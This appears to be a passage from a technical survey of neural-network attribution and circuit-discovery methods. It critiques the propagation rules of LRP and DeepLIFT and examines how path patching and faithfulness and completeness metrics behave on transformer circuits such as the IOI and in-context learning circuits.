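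Using x₁ twice does not by itself earn it more credit. If the network computes x₁² in one hidden unit, passes x₂ through another, and multiplies the two, it still uses x₁ twice, but layer-by-layer Shapley values give x₁ and x₂ ½ each.

The error doesn't require a reused input either. Let y = (x₁x₂)x₃, again with every input at 1 and a baseline of 0. The layer-by-layer scores are ¼, ¼ and ½, but the exact Shapley values are ⅓ each because the three inputs play identical roles. The scores differ because the top-layer calculation counts x₃ as switching on after the product x₁x₂ in half of all orders, whereas x₃ comes last in only a third of the orders of the three inputs.

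Integrated gradients has the same problem when applied to each layer separately. In the first example it gives ½ and ½ for each product, so the combined scores are again ¾ and ¼. Applied to the whole function x₁²x₂, it gives ⅔ and ⅓. As the inputs move in a straight line from 0 to 1, with both equal to α, the hidden units follow the curve (α², α), but the top-layer calculation uses a straight line for them too.

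Conductance, which Sarpong and Commey describe, avoids this mismatch. It scores hidden units by integrating along the path they actually take as the inputs change. In the example, this gives h₁ a score of ⅔ and h₂ ⅓. Splitting the same integrals among the inputs also gives ⅔ and ⅓, which matches integrated gradients for the whole function. Conductance is slower than a single backward pass because it evaluates the network at many points between the baseline and the input.

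### Implementation invariance

The objection that Sundararajan and colleagues raise against LRP, that its scores can differ between networks that compute the same function, also applies to DeepLIFT. They call the missing property implementation invariance. Exact Shapley values and integrated gradients have it for input scores, because both depend only on the function. The paper's counterexample consists of two networks:

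f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

They have the same output for every input. That output is 1 at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, and 0 when both inputs are 0.

DeepLIFT's Rescale rule multiplies the contributions to a ReLU by the ratio of its change in output to its change in input. In f, the input to the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1, so the ratio is ½. The scores are therefore ½ · 3 = 1.5 for x₁ and ½ · (−1) = −0.5 for x₂. In g, the input to the outer ReLU rises from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 1, and the scores are 2 for x₁, through the inner ReLU, and −1 for x₂. Both pairs add up to 1. Exact Shapley values and integrated gradients both give 1.5 and −0.5 for either function, which DeepLIFT happens to match only on f.

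Sundararajan and colleagues explain the failure by saying that the chain rule does not hold for finite changes. They write that, in general,

Δf/Δg ≠ (Δf/Δh) · (Δh/Δg)

But if f, g and h are single numbers, Δh cancels and the two sides are equal. A chain of one-variable functions therefore composes without error, however nonlinear the functions are. Each unit in the chain has only one input, which gets all of its credit. Errors can arise when a unit has several inputs, because a rule must then split a finite change between them, and the split can depend on where the network's intermediate steps are. The paper's conclusion is still correct, because its two-input counterexample establishes it without the formula.

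This criticism applies to scores for the network's inputs. In the two-layer example, ½ and ½ are valid Shapley values for h₁ and h₂ if we imagine that someone could set those units independently. But combining them with the scores from the layer below does not give Shapley values for x₁ and x₂. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSHAP does not guarantee implementation invariance, and suggest using it for debugging and for finding leads to investigate. For high-stakes decisions, they prefer either methods that satisfy the axioms and are run to completion or models that are interpretable to begin with.

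### How relevance can forget the output

A more serious defect of some propagation rules is that their scores hardly depend on the later layers. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) traces this to passing back only positive relevance, as the z⁺-rule does.

For these rules, every entry in the matrix of shares is zero or positive. The paper proves that if a sequence of non-negative matrices converges to a matrix with no zero column and no two columns at right angles, the product of the matrices approaches a matrix of rank one. A rank-one matrix sends every vector to a multiple of the same vector, so the scores at the input have the same relative sizes whatever relevance the later layers pass back.

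The proof uses a geometric idea. The columns of the first matrix span a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix produces positive combinations of those columns, which lie inside the cone. The cone narrows with each multiplication until it is almost a single line.

A small example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose every layer has two units and the matrix of shares

0.7  0.4

0.3  0.6

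If all the relevance starts on the first unit, the layer below receives 0.7 and 0.3, and if it all starts on the second, the layer below receives 0.4 and 0.6. The first unit's relevance in that layer differs by 0.3 between the two cases. The difference falls to 0.09 after two layers and about 0.002 after five, when both starting points give approximately 0.57 and 0.43. Every step conserves the total because each column adds up to 1, but after five layers almost all information about where the relevance started is lost.

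Real networks have finitely many layers, and the theorem doesn't establish how many are enough. Sixt and colleagues therefore tested the effect on two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and on a small six-layer network, using 200 validation images. In one test they replaced the weights with random values, starting from the last layer, and checked whether the map of pixel scores changed. In another they compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. The affected methods produced nearly identical maps in both tests, and in the first test this held even after some convolutional layers of VGG-16 were randomized.

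They also replaced the relevance at a late layer with two different random vectors, propagated both backwards, and measured the cosine similarity between the results, where 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. For most rules, the similarity reached at least 0.99. In the six-layer network, the median for the z⁺-rule was above 0.999999.

DeepLIFT and LRP with the z-rule did not converge in this way. The z-rule allows negative shares, and in networks of this kind it is equivalent to gradient times input, which does not converge either. DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each influence the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. A popular version of LRP that weights positive contributions by 2 and negative ones by 1 also converged, so allowing some negative relevance isn't always enough to prevent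 convergence.

Using the z-rule for the last few layers and a positive rule for the rest only partly fixes the problem. In VGG-16, the maps then changed when the weights did, but mostly in how bright or dark whole regions were. The later layers could not change which details stood out within a region.

A map that ignores the later layers may still be useful. Sixt and colleagues note that low-level features could be enough to locate signs of Alzheimer's disease in a brain scan, where the whole brain is affected and there is little conflicting evidence. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that such maps represent the input information the network uses, and that reading them as scores is a mistake. This interpretation may explain why the maps look meaningful, but it gives up the claim that they divide the output among the pixels.

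### LRP in transformers

Transformers need extra rules because they multiply activations together. An attention head computes scores from its queries Q and keys K, turns them into attention weights A with a softmax, and multiplies A by the values V. CP-LRP, from 2022, treats A as a constant and sends all the relevance of the output to V. AttnLRP, from 2024, gives half to A and half to V, then passes A's half back through the softmax and splits the result equally between Q and K. Later work such as *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP to compute relevance scores for tokens.

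Splitting a product into equal halves makes the result depend on the order of multiplication. You and colleagues illustrate this with y = x₁x₂x₃ at the values 2, 3 and 4, where y = 24:

| Order of multiplication | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

Setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24, whichever order the network uses. This drop is the input's leave-one-out score. The score is implementation invariant but not additive, since the three scores add up to 72.

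To test the same problem in a trained network, You and colleagues built a small attention model without a softmax and trained it to classify handwritten digits. Without the softmax, (QKᵀ)V and Q(KᵀV) are equal, so the researchers could compare two versions with the same weights and outputs. AttnLRP's pixel scores for the two versions correlated at only 0.79 with each other, and at 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out scores. Integrated gradients gave both versions the same scores, but these correlated at −0.37 with leave-one-out scores. Implementation invariance therefore doesn't guarantee that scores will match the effects of removing inputs.

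The softmax rule causes further problems. For one row of attention scores, it is

R(Zᵢ) = Zᵢ · (R(Aᵢ) − Aᵢ · Σₖ R(Aₖ))

You et al. describe AttnLRP's rules as conserving relevance locally, but its softmax rule does not always do so. Suppose the scores are 2 and 0, so the attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the first weight has a relevance of 1 while the second has 0. The rule passes back 0.24 and 0, so 0.76 of the relevance is lost. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* uses a similar approximation and correctly calls it non-conservative.

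Adding 1 to both scores also changes the relevance the rule assigns, to 0.36 and −0.12, even though the attention weights and the model's output stay the same.

An analyst can also lose relevance when reporting the scores. Some transformers add a position vector to each token's embedding before the first layer. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) proves that if the analyst leaves out the relevance assigned to these vectors, the remaining scores no longer add up to the total.

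For a more realistic test, You and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base, a 12-layer transformer, on two sentiment datasets. SST contains short excerpts from film reviews, and IMDB contains longer reviews. They masked one token at a time and correlated the change in the logit with each method's scores.

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB |
|---|---|---|
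| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Treating the attention weights as constants more than doubled the correlation on SST but made almost no difference on IMDB. You et al. suggest that longer texts contain more correlated features.

When the constant-attention rule was applied to only some of the layers, the greatest improvements came from the middle and late layers. On SST, changing a single layer helped most around layers 6 and 10. When layers were changed cumulatively from the first one upwards, the correlation rose steeply from layer 6. In the earlier layers, AttnLRP's own rules were sometimes better.

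They conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error. The experiment supports a slightly weaker conclusion, because CP-LRP removes both the softmax rule and the equal split between A and V, and either change could have caused the improvement.

A token may matter only because it makes a head attend to a different token. CP-LRP misses this influence within the head because it treats attention as constant and gives no relevance to queries and keys. Its better correlation on SST suggests that, for this model and task, including the influence with AttnLRP's rules introduces more error than leaving it out.

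### Composed scores and whole-layer scores

Leave-one-out measures something different from a share of the output, so some disagreement between the two is unsurprising. Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) make a more direct comparison in *LIG* by using the same method for the parts of a layer and for the whole layer. Layer-wise Integrated Gradients (LIG) measures how much each token's vector at the start of a transformer layer contributes to a given token's vector at the end.

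They first apply integrated gradients to each attention head, to find how much input token i contributes to the head's output at position j. They do the same for the rest of the layer, which includes the MLP, to find how much each head contributes to the final vector at position j. The composed score adds up the products over all heads:

composed score(i, j) = Σₕ (token i's share of head h) · (head h's share of the final vector)

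They then apply integrated gradients to the whole layer at once. Since the output is a vector, all three calculations attribute the length of its change from the baseline. The researchers scale the shares to add up to 1, so the composed scores and the whole-layer scores do too.

On 1,700 sentences in BERT-base, the two sets of scores still differed, by an average distance of 0.214 when the baseline for the whole layer was the output token's own vector and 0.769 when it was zero. These are the smallest distances among the combinations of baselines that Suzuki and colleagues tried for the composed scores. Moving 15% of the credit from one token to another produces a distance of about 0.21, and moving 54% about 0.76.

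Suzuki and colleagues warn against comparing distances across whole-layer baselines. The likely reason is the residual connection, which carries each token's vector past the attention heads. With a zero baseline, the whole-layer calculation varies this vector but the calculation for the MLP part holds it fixed, so the composed scores leave out a direct route from each token to itself. With the token's own vector as the baseline, the token's score for itself is zero in both calculations, so this difference disappears. When the researchers added an estimate of this self-score back to the whole-layer side, the smallest distance rose to 0.784.

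Much of the larger gap may therefore come from the missing route rather than from multiplying the shares. The figure of 0.214 measures the composition error more cleanly, although it covers a single layer at a time and ignores each token's contribution to itself.

### Why the methods can still do well on deletion tests

Defenders of propagation rules can point to their results on deletion tests, which remove inputs in order of their scores. A good ranking should make the output fall quickly when the highest-scoring inputs go first and slowly when the lowest-scoring ones do. You and colleagues measured the difference between the two on the same BERT models, with higher values for better rankings:

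| Method | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | 6.36 |

Both versions of LRP scored higher than leave-one-out, and about twice as high on IMDB. Like single ablation, leave-one-out can miss redundancy. If "wonderful" appears twice in a review, removing either occurrence may change little, whereas a deletion test removes many tokens together. So LRP's weak correlation with leave-one-out is not enough to show that LRP's scores are poor.

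DeepSHAP has similar results. Chen and colleagues tested it on a neural network that extracts features from images of handwritten digits and passes them to a set of decision trees. When they removed the top 10% of pixels, DeepSHAP's ranking did better than KernelSHAP's and LIME's, two popular methods that treat the model as a black box. It was comparable to IME, which estimates Shapley values by sampling, and ran about ten times faster.

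These are good reasons to use propagation rules for ranking inputs, but deletion tests can miss the errors described above. In the two-layer example, removing either input reduces the output to zero, so scores of ¾ and ¼ get the same result as ½ and ½ or any other pair. With the product of three inputs, both orders of multiplication also pass equally well, although they give different scores.

Deletion tests on images can also fail to detect scores that ignore the later layers. Sixt and colleagues point out that most standard image datasets show one main object per picture, so a map that highlights the object will look right whichever class it is meant to explain. A stricter test called ROAR retrains the model after removing the pixels, but it did not separate integrated gradients, which depends on every layer, from guided backpropagation, which largely ignores the later ones. Both did worse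 than a random ranking of the pixels.

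## Path patching and the completeness of circuits

Unlike propagation rules, which divide credit among all of a network's connections at once, path patching tests chosen connections by experiment. A researcher changes what one component sends to another, holds the other routes fixed and measures the output. Each result is exact for that experiment. Researchers use these results to assemble circuits, which can still leave out parts of the mechanism, so they also need to test the circuit as a whole.

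### Tracing one path

*Interpretability in the Wild* introduced path patching to trace the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small. Suppose the researcher wants to know whether head A influences the answer through the query of a later head B. The experiment needs an original prompt, such as the one about Mary and John, and a new prompt with the same wording but three unrelated names. It takes four runs:

1. Run the model on the new prompt and save the activations.
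2. Run it on the original prompt and save those too.
3. Run the original prompt again, but give head A its output from the new prompt and freeze every other attention head at its original output. Save the query that B computes from this input.
4. Run the original prompt once more, give B the saved query, let everything after B recompute, and measure the change in the logit difference.

Freezing the other heads in the third run blocks every path from A to B that passes through another head. The MLP layers between A and B still recompute, so their response counts as part of the "direct" path. McGrath and colleagues used a narrower definition that also holds the MLP layers fixed. Both definitions are exact but can give different results.

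The researchers worked backwards from the logits. They first patched the path from each head to the output, which identified the three name movers and two negative name movers. They then patched paths into the name movers' queries and found the four heads in layers 7 and 8 that make the name movers attend less to the repeated name, which the paper calls "S-inhibition" heads. Including the heads that detect the repetition and the backup name movers, the circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

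### Exact effects that do not add up

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths from input to output. They write the whole network as one formula and give each occurrence of the input its own copy. For a network with two layers f₀ and f₁ and a residual stream,

y = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

becomes

y = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

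Each copy belongs to one path, so a researcher can corrupt a path by changing its copy and leaving the others alone.

To see how the effects combine, let f₀(x) = 2x and f₁(z) = z², with x = 1 on the clean prompt and x = 0 on the corrupted one. The output is 12 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

| Path | Fall in y from corrupting it in the clean run | Rise in y from restoring it in the corrupted run |
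|---|---|---|
| x → f₀ → f₁ → y | 8 | 4 |
| x → f₁ → y | 5 | 1 |
| x → f₀ → y | 2 | 2 |
| x → y | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the four effects | 16 | 8 |
| All four paths together | 12 | 12 |

The mismatch comes from the two paths that meet in f₁. On the clean prompt, f₁ computes (2 + 1)² = 4 + 1 + 4, where the last 4 is a cross term that depends on both paths. Corrupting either path removes the whole cross term, so the first column includes it twice. Restoring either path alone does not bring it back, so the second column omits it.

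The output of an AND gate, y = pq, is a single cross term. Suppose p and q arrive by separate paths, and both are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting either path alone lowers y from 1 to 0, so the two effects add up to 2, but corrupting both paths together lowers y by only 1. In the corrupted run, restoring either path alone has no effect.

An OR gate, y = p + q − pq, reverses the pattern. Corrupting either path alone has no effect because the other still keeps y at 1. Restoring either path alone raises y from 0 to 1, so the two effects add up to 2. Patching in only one direction therefore misses one kind of gate, as Heimersheim and Nanda warned, and also overcounts the other.

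Averaging the two directions gives the correct total in all three examples, but not in general. For an AND gate with three inputs, each path has an effect of 1 when corrupted and 0 when restored, so the averages add up to 1.5.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues ran into this problem in a two-layer language model with two induction heads. According to the standard account, an earlier head labels each token with the token before it. The induction head then attends to a token whose label matches the current token, and copies it. If so, only a few paths should matter for the induction heads' keys, queries and values. The researchers corrupted all the other paths into one of these inputs and measured the average absolute change in the model's loss. They scaled the result so that 100% means no change and 0% means as much change as corrupting everything that passes through the two heads.

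The short list explained 64.1% when they restricted only the values, 48.7% when they restricted only the queries, and 53.3% when they restricted only the keys. When they restricted all three together, it explained 28.2%. The unexplained shares of the separate tests add up to 134%, but the joint test left only 72% unexplained. Interactions are one likely cause of this difference. The measure could be another, because it averages absolute changes, and changes in opposite directions partly cancel when they happen together.

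The low joint score was useful because it led the researchers to look for missing paths. They found that the heads match as many as three recent tokens rather than one, and that one head also copies earlier words without any match. Adding the paths for these behaviours raised the joint score to 73.5%.

Testing every path separately is impractical in larger models. GPT-2 Small has 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers, and a path can go through or around each one. This gives 2²⁴ paths, or about 17 million, before splitting the attention layers into heads and token positions.

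### Testing a circuit as a whole

A researcher can run the circuit alone instead of adding up path effects. *Interpretability in the Wild* does this by ablating every head outside the circuit, which means replacing the head's output with its average over prompts that have the same template but three unrelated names. Let F be the average logit difference, M the full model and C the circuit. The paper proposes three criteria.

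Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform like the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. Completeness requires the two to stay similar when the researcher removes the same heads from both. For every subset K of the circuit,

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. Minimality requires every head in the circuit to matter in some condition: for each head v, there should be a set K such that removing v after K changes F substantially.

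If a model contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, and either is enough to produce the answer (an OR gate), C₁ is perfectly faithful by itself even though it omits C₂. The completeness test exposes the omission when K is the whole of C₁, because removing K leaves the circuit empty while the model still works through C₂. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give a similar example in which nine identical voters decide the output by majority. Any five of them explain the output perfectly, so a perfect faithfulness score shows that a set of paths is sufficient but not that it is complete.

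The IOI circuit did well on faithfulness, keeping 87% of the full model's logit difference (3.10 of 3.56). But the ablation left every MLP layer in place. When the researchers ablated all the MLP layers after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the circuit's 26 heads cannot perform the task without components outside the circuit.

The completeness results were mixed. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small errors, but a greedy search found subsets with errors of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not explain what the circuit was missing. Later, adding the eight heads found by Conditional Co-Ablation roughly halved the error on one such test.

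Every head passed the minimality test, though some barely did. For example, after the name movers and negative heads were removed, removing one of the backups lowered the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41, a drop equal to just over 1% of the full model's value.

A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. By this measure it was more faithful than the full circuit, although the completeness tests with random subsets and whole classes of heads showed that it was missing more. Its good score probably comes from errors that cancel. Removing the two negative heads from the full circuit raised the logit difference to 4.07, above the model's 3.56, while removing helpful heads lowers it.

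Any search for a pruned model that preserves the original output can exploit this kind of cancellation. Suppose y = a + b − c, with a = 3 and b = c = 2. A circuit that contains only a outputs 3, the same as the full model, because ablating b and c removes two equal and opposite contributions. The circuit also passes the completeness test. Removing a leaves an output of 0 in both the circuit and the model, and the test never removes b or c separately because they lie outside the circuit. But on a prompt where b is 2 and c is 0, the model outputs 5 and the circuit still outputs 3. If c exceeds b by 2 equally often, the errors cancel in the average over prompts.

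The IOI circuit helped the researchers predict how the model fails. Since the circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, they added a sentence that repeated the other name, such as "Mary had a good day." The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated the subject's name instead, the model preferred the wrong name only 0.4% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit, but the result is evidence about the model's normal behaviour that does not depend on how ablation is done.

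### The score depends on the ablation

The 87% figure comes from one particular way of ablating the rest of the model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same IOI circuit in other ways. They varied whether they ablated whole heads or only the connections between them, whether they used average activations or activations from another prompt, and whether they ablated the circuit's heads at token positions where the circuit does not use them. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%.

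Ablating connections gave much higher scores than ablating heads. Replacing activations with those from other prompts gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. Ablating at every token position lowered the scores further. The scores even depended on the number of prompts used to compute the averages.

The original paper describes the circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, so the test that suits it best is the one that ablates the other connections at those positions. This test gave a median score well over 100%, which means that the omitted connections lower the logit difference on balance, and that the circuit leaves out something the model normally does.

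The score also depends on whether averaging over prompts comes before or after taking the percentage. *Interpretability in the Wild* averages the logit differences first. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.3. Averaging first gives a score of 80%. Taking the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 300%, which average 188%. Miller and colleagues found the same pattern in the real data, where a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of per cent. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

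To find out whether a better search could settle such disagreements, they turned to tiny transformers whose weights come from a known program. One computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". It has an attention head that uses each token's position, which it receives through a connection from the input. Replacing that connection's activation with one from another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same on every prompt, but replacing it with zero destroys the information. The connection is therefore part of the correct circuit under zero ablation but not under replacement from another prompt. Three automated searches seemed to fail when the researchers graded them against the zero-ablation circuit, but all three were perfect when graded against the circuit for replacement from another prompt.

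Miller and colleagues conclude that researchers must specify the ablation and the measure, as well as the set of prompts, to define a correct circuit. An experiment by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues shows how the choice of ablation changes what is being tested. They gave GPT-2 Small a sentence that ends with a number and a hyphen, which the model usually completes with a larger number. Adding noise to the input of one head in layer 5 reduced the probability of a numerical completion from 88.1% to 82.5%. Replacing the head's activation with its activation from a prompt with a different number left the probability at 88.0%. The head may help the model recognize that the text contains a number. Only the noise can reveal this role, because both prompts used in the replacement contain a number.

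### Why automated searches miss half of an OR gate

Most automated searches for circuits start from the clean run and corrupt connections, so they have trouble with OR gates. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) classifies a component's incoming connections as forming an AND gate, an OR gate or an "ADDER" gate, in which the inputs contribute independently. It then works out how three kinds of search handle each gate.

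Suppose B is active if either A₁ or A₂ is. ACDC tests connections one at a time and permanently removes those that seem unimportant. If it tests A₁ first, it removes A₁ because the output does not change while A₂ is still there. It then keeps A₂ because removing that too would change the output. If it tests A₂ first, it keeps A₁ instead. Edge attribution patching estimates each connection's effect while the other is intact, so it misses both. Edge Pruning learns a mask over all the connections together. It keeps one connection because removing both would change the output, and drops the other because the method favors small circuits. Which one it keeps depends on the mask's initial values.

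Searching in the other direction, by restoring clean activations in the corrupted run, finds every connection of an OR gate but only part of an AND gate. Both directions find all the connections of an ADDER gate.

The remedy is to search in both directions and combine the results. This avoids testing combinations of connections, whose number grows exponentially. For ACDC and edge attribution patching, Chen and colleagues add the effects measured in the two directions. For Edge Pruning, they learn two masks and average them. With exact effects, each input to a two-input AND or OR gate has a sum of 1, the same as each input to an ADDER gate whose inputs contribute ½ each. With three or more inputs, the sum favours AND and OR gates, for the reason given above.

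Comparing the two searches also suggests which type of gate each connection belongs to. Chen and colleagues label a connection AND if only the corrupting search finds it, OR if only the restoring search does, and ADDER if both do. The labels depend on the two circuits being about the same size, since a larger circuit will contain ADDER connections that the smaller one left out. They also depend on which prompt counts as clean. If p and q are 0 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one, the AND gate y = pq behaves like an OR gate, because corrupting one input changes nothing but restoring one changes the output from 1 to 0. The label therefore describes how a component responds to changes between two particular prompts, not a fixed property of its wiring.

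In the IOI circuit, the labels make intuitive sense. Connections labelled AND tend to come from heads with different functions, as when an induction head needs both a duplicate-token head and a previous-token head. Connections labelled OR mostly come from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head, as would be expected if those heads were redundant.

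Chen and colleagues tested the combined search on three tasks in GPT-2 Small, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. They measured completeness by removing the circuit from the model and seeing how much performance dropped. Removing the combined circuits did more damage than removing standard circuits of the same size, and the difference was greatest for edge attribution patching. This test is easier to pass than the one in *Interpretability in the Wild*. A circuit can pass it by including only one connection from each AND gate, or by including connections that the model needs for every task.

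They also ran each search with 30 random seeds and counted how many connections differed between pairs of circuits. The table shows how much the combined search reduced the average number of differences on the IOI task.

| Connections in each circuit | ACDC | Edge attribution patching | Edge Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

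Two circuits of 1,000 connections can differ by at most 2,000 connections, so the reduction for Edge Pruning is about 4.5% of the maximum. The paper reports only the reductions, so it is unclear how unstable the combined circuits still are. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) found that circuits from another method, EAP-IG, also vary considerably in structure and are sensitive to the method's settings.

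The combined search did not make circuits significantly more faithful overall. This is expected because the second connection of an OR gate adds nothing to faithfulness and takes up a place that another connection could have filled. Chen and colleagues accept that the benefit is so far mostly theoretical. Finding both connections could matter for disabling a behaviour, since blocking only one would leave the behaviour intact.

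### A circuit for in-context learning

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) applied these tests to three much larger models, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, all without instruction tuning. It studied how a model learns an arbitrary labelling from its prompt. The prompt lists short sentences, each followed by an invented label, such as "foo" after pleasant experiences and "bar" after unpleasant ones. It ends with a new sentence for the model to label.

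In Qwen3-4B, about twenty "writer" heads in the middle layers store the class of each sentence at the label that follows it. At the end of the prompt, two heads compute the class of the new sentence. About ninety "reader" heads compare that class with the stored ones and collect the matching labels, and "copier" heads in the last six layers turn the result into logits. A signal that some label has appeared more than once enables this lookup. Another two dozen heads, the "brakes", suppress the most recent label so that the model does not favour it.

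Two of the paper's most precise results provide no evidence about this mechanism. In one, Gao and Gao swapped the two labels throughout a prompt. This lowered Qwen's margin (the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label) by 7.18 nats, which are units of natural logarithm. They then ran the original prompt and patched in the keys and values from the swapped prompt at every layer, but only at the label tokens, which reproduced the change exactly.

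Copying the label tokens' keys and values from the exchanged run at every layer would reproduce that run's output in any transformer, including an untrained one. The two prompts differ only at the label tokens, and information about those tokens reaches other positions only through their keys and values. The other positions therefore start out matching the exchanged run, and because they receive the same information at each layer, they still match it at the output. Gao and Gao treat the result as a check on their code. Patching only the values, and only in layers 21 to 29, is more informative because its result isn't guaranteed. That patch reproduced 86% of the change.

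The contributions computed by direct logit attribution summed to the model's margin with an average error of 0.045 nats in Qwen and 0.048 in SmolLM3. On prompts with twelve examples, Qwen's margin was 0.68. Attention in the last six layers contributed 0.66, attention in the readers' layers 0.14, and the late MLP layers −0.11.

These scores give most of the credit to the copiers, which write last, but patching shows that the readers also have a large effect. When Gao and Gao replaced an example sentence with one of the opposite class, the margin on prompts with rare-word labels fell by 1.80. When they patched in only the outputs of twenty readers from the changed prompt, the margin fell by 1.08, or 60% of the full effect.

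They then used a form of path patching to trace how the readers' output reaches the answer. Holding the inputs of the attention heads in the last six layers fixed shrank the effect of the patch from 1.08 to 0.81. Holding the inputs of the MLP layers fixed too shrank it to 0.39. They conclude that about a quarter of the effect passes through late attention heads, about 40% through late MLP layers, and the rest goes straight to the logits. The first two shares depend on the order of the steps, because a route that runs from the readers through a late head to an MLP layer is counted under whichever component is blocked first, in this case attention. In Llama, blocking the late layers did not reduce the effect at all, so its readers seem to reach the logits without copiers.

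### How much the named heads reproduce

To test whether the heads they name are enough to produce the answer, which neither identity does, Gao and Gao left those heads unchanged at the final position and replaced the output of every other head there with its output on another prompt with the same pair of labels. The table shows the change in Qwen's margin, in nats. Before any replacement, the margin was 0.55 for symbol labels such as "foo" and 1.14 for rare words.

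| Heads kept at the final position | Change, symbol labels | Change, rare-word labels |
|---|---|---|
| 79 named heads | −0.28 | −0.47 |
| About 79 random heads from the same layers | −0.65 | −0.98 |
| None | −0.69 | −0.95 |
| 189 named heads | +0.89 | +1.26 |
| 189 random heads from the same layers | −0.64 | −0.98 |

Gao and Gao write that 79 heads keep about 60% of the margin, but the figures in the table work out to 49% for symbols and 59% for rare words. Using average outputs instead of those from another prompt raises these to 60% and 77%. In each case, the named heads do far better than random ones.

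The circuit of 189 heads, about 16% of the model's 1,152, more than doubles the margin. Gao and Gao describe it as complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, because removing the other heads there does not lower the margin. But removing them raises the margin, by 0.40 and 0.99 in layers 20 to 27 and by 0.35 and 0.65 in layers 28 to 35. On balance, the omitted heads in these layers reduce the margin, so a full account of the model's behaviour would have to include them. The search may have contributed to the overshoot, because in the reader layers it added heads whose removal lowered the margin.

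The circuit of 189 heads is 0.89 and 1.26 nats from the intact model on the faithfulness measure from *Interpretability in the Wild*. Keeping no heads at all gives a closer match (0.69 and 0.95), even though the model without any of these heads can hardly do the task. The circuit does the task, but too confidently. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the 189 heads can retrieve the label, but not that they reproduce the strength of the model's preference.

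The result also depends heavily on what replaces the omitted heads. When Gao and Gao used average outputs over ordinary text, the margin with the named heads fell to −0.79 for rare words and −0.88 for symbols. The margins were −0.83 and −0.79 with random heads, and −0.82 and −0.81 with no heads, so the test no longer distinguished keeping the circuit from keeping no heads. The ordinary-text averages were 2.5 times further from the heads' usual outputs than averages over the task's prompts were, and replacing about a thousand heads with them probably pushed the later layers far outside their normal range.

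An early version of the test also contained a subtler mistake. It took the replacement outputs from the next prompt in the dataset, which often contained the same sentences with the other pair of labels. Since that prompt had the same pattern of classes, the omitted heads still supplied useful information. The 79-head circuit therefore appeared to exceed the intact model's margin on symbol labels by 0.49, whereas with a properly matched prompt it fell short by 0.28.

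All of these tests ablate heads only at the final position. The whole model runs as usual at every earlier position, so the tests don't examine how it stores the classes and labels. The evidence for that comes from the separate patching experiments.

### Heads that matter only in groups

Ablating components one at a time would have missed most of this circuit. Removing any single reader in Qwen lowers the margin by at most 0.09, but removing 20 together lowers it by 0.74. Removing the 24 brakes raises it by 1.39, compared with 0.22 for 24 random heads.

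The contrast is sharper in Llama. Gao and Gao removed each of the 288 heads in layers 16 to 27 separately. No single removal changed the margin by more than 0.12, and 271 changed it by less than 0.03. They then took the 24 heads whose individual removal had raised the margin most and removed them together on new prompts. This raised the margin by 1.90 (95% interval 1.12 to 2.67), while removing 24 random heads raised it by 0.12.

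The heads probably back each other up, although these figures do not quite prove it. At most 17 heads had single effects above 0.03, so the separate effects could add up to 1.90 only if nearly all of those 17 were brakes with effects close to the maximum. Gao and Gao report the sums directly for one group of heads in Qwen. Removing all the unnamed heads in layers 22 and 23 at once lowered the margin by 0.36 on rare-word labels, while their separate effects added up to a fall of only 0.01.

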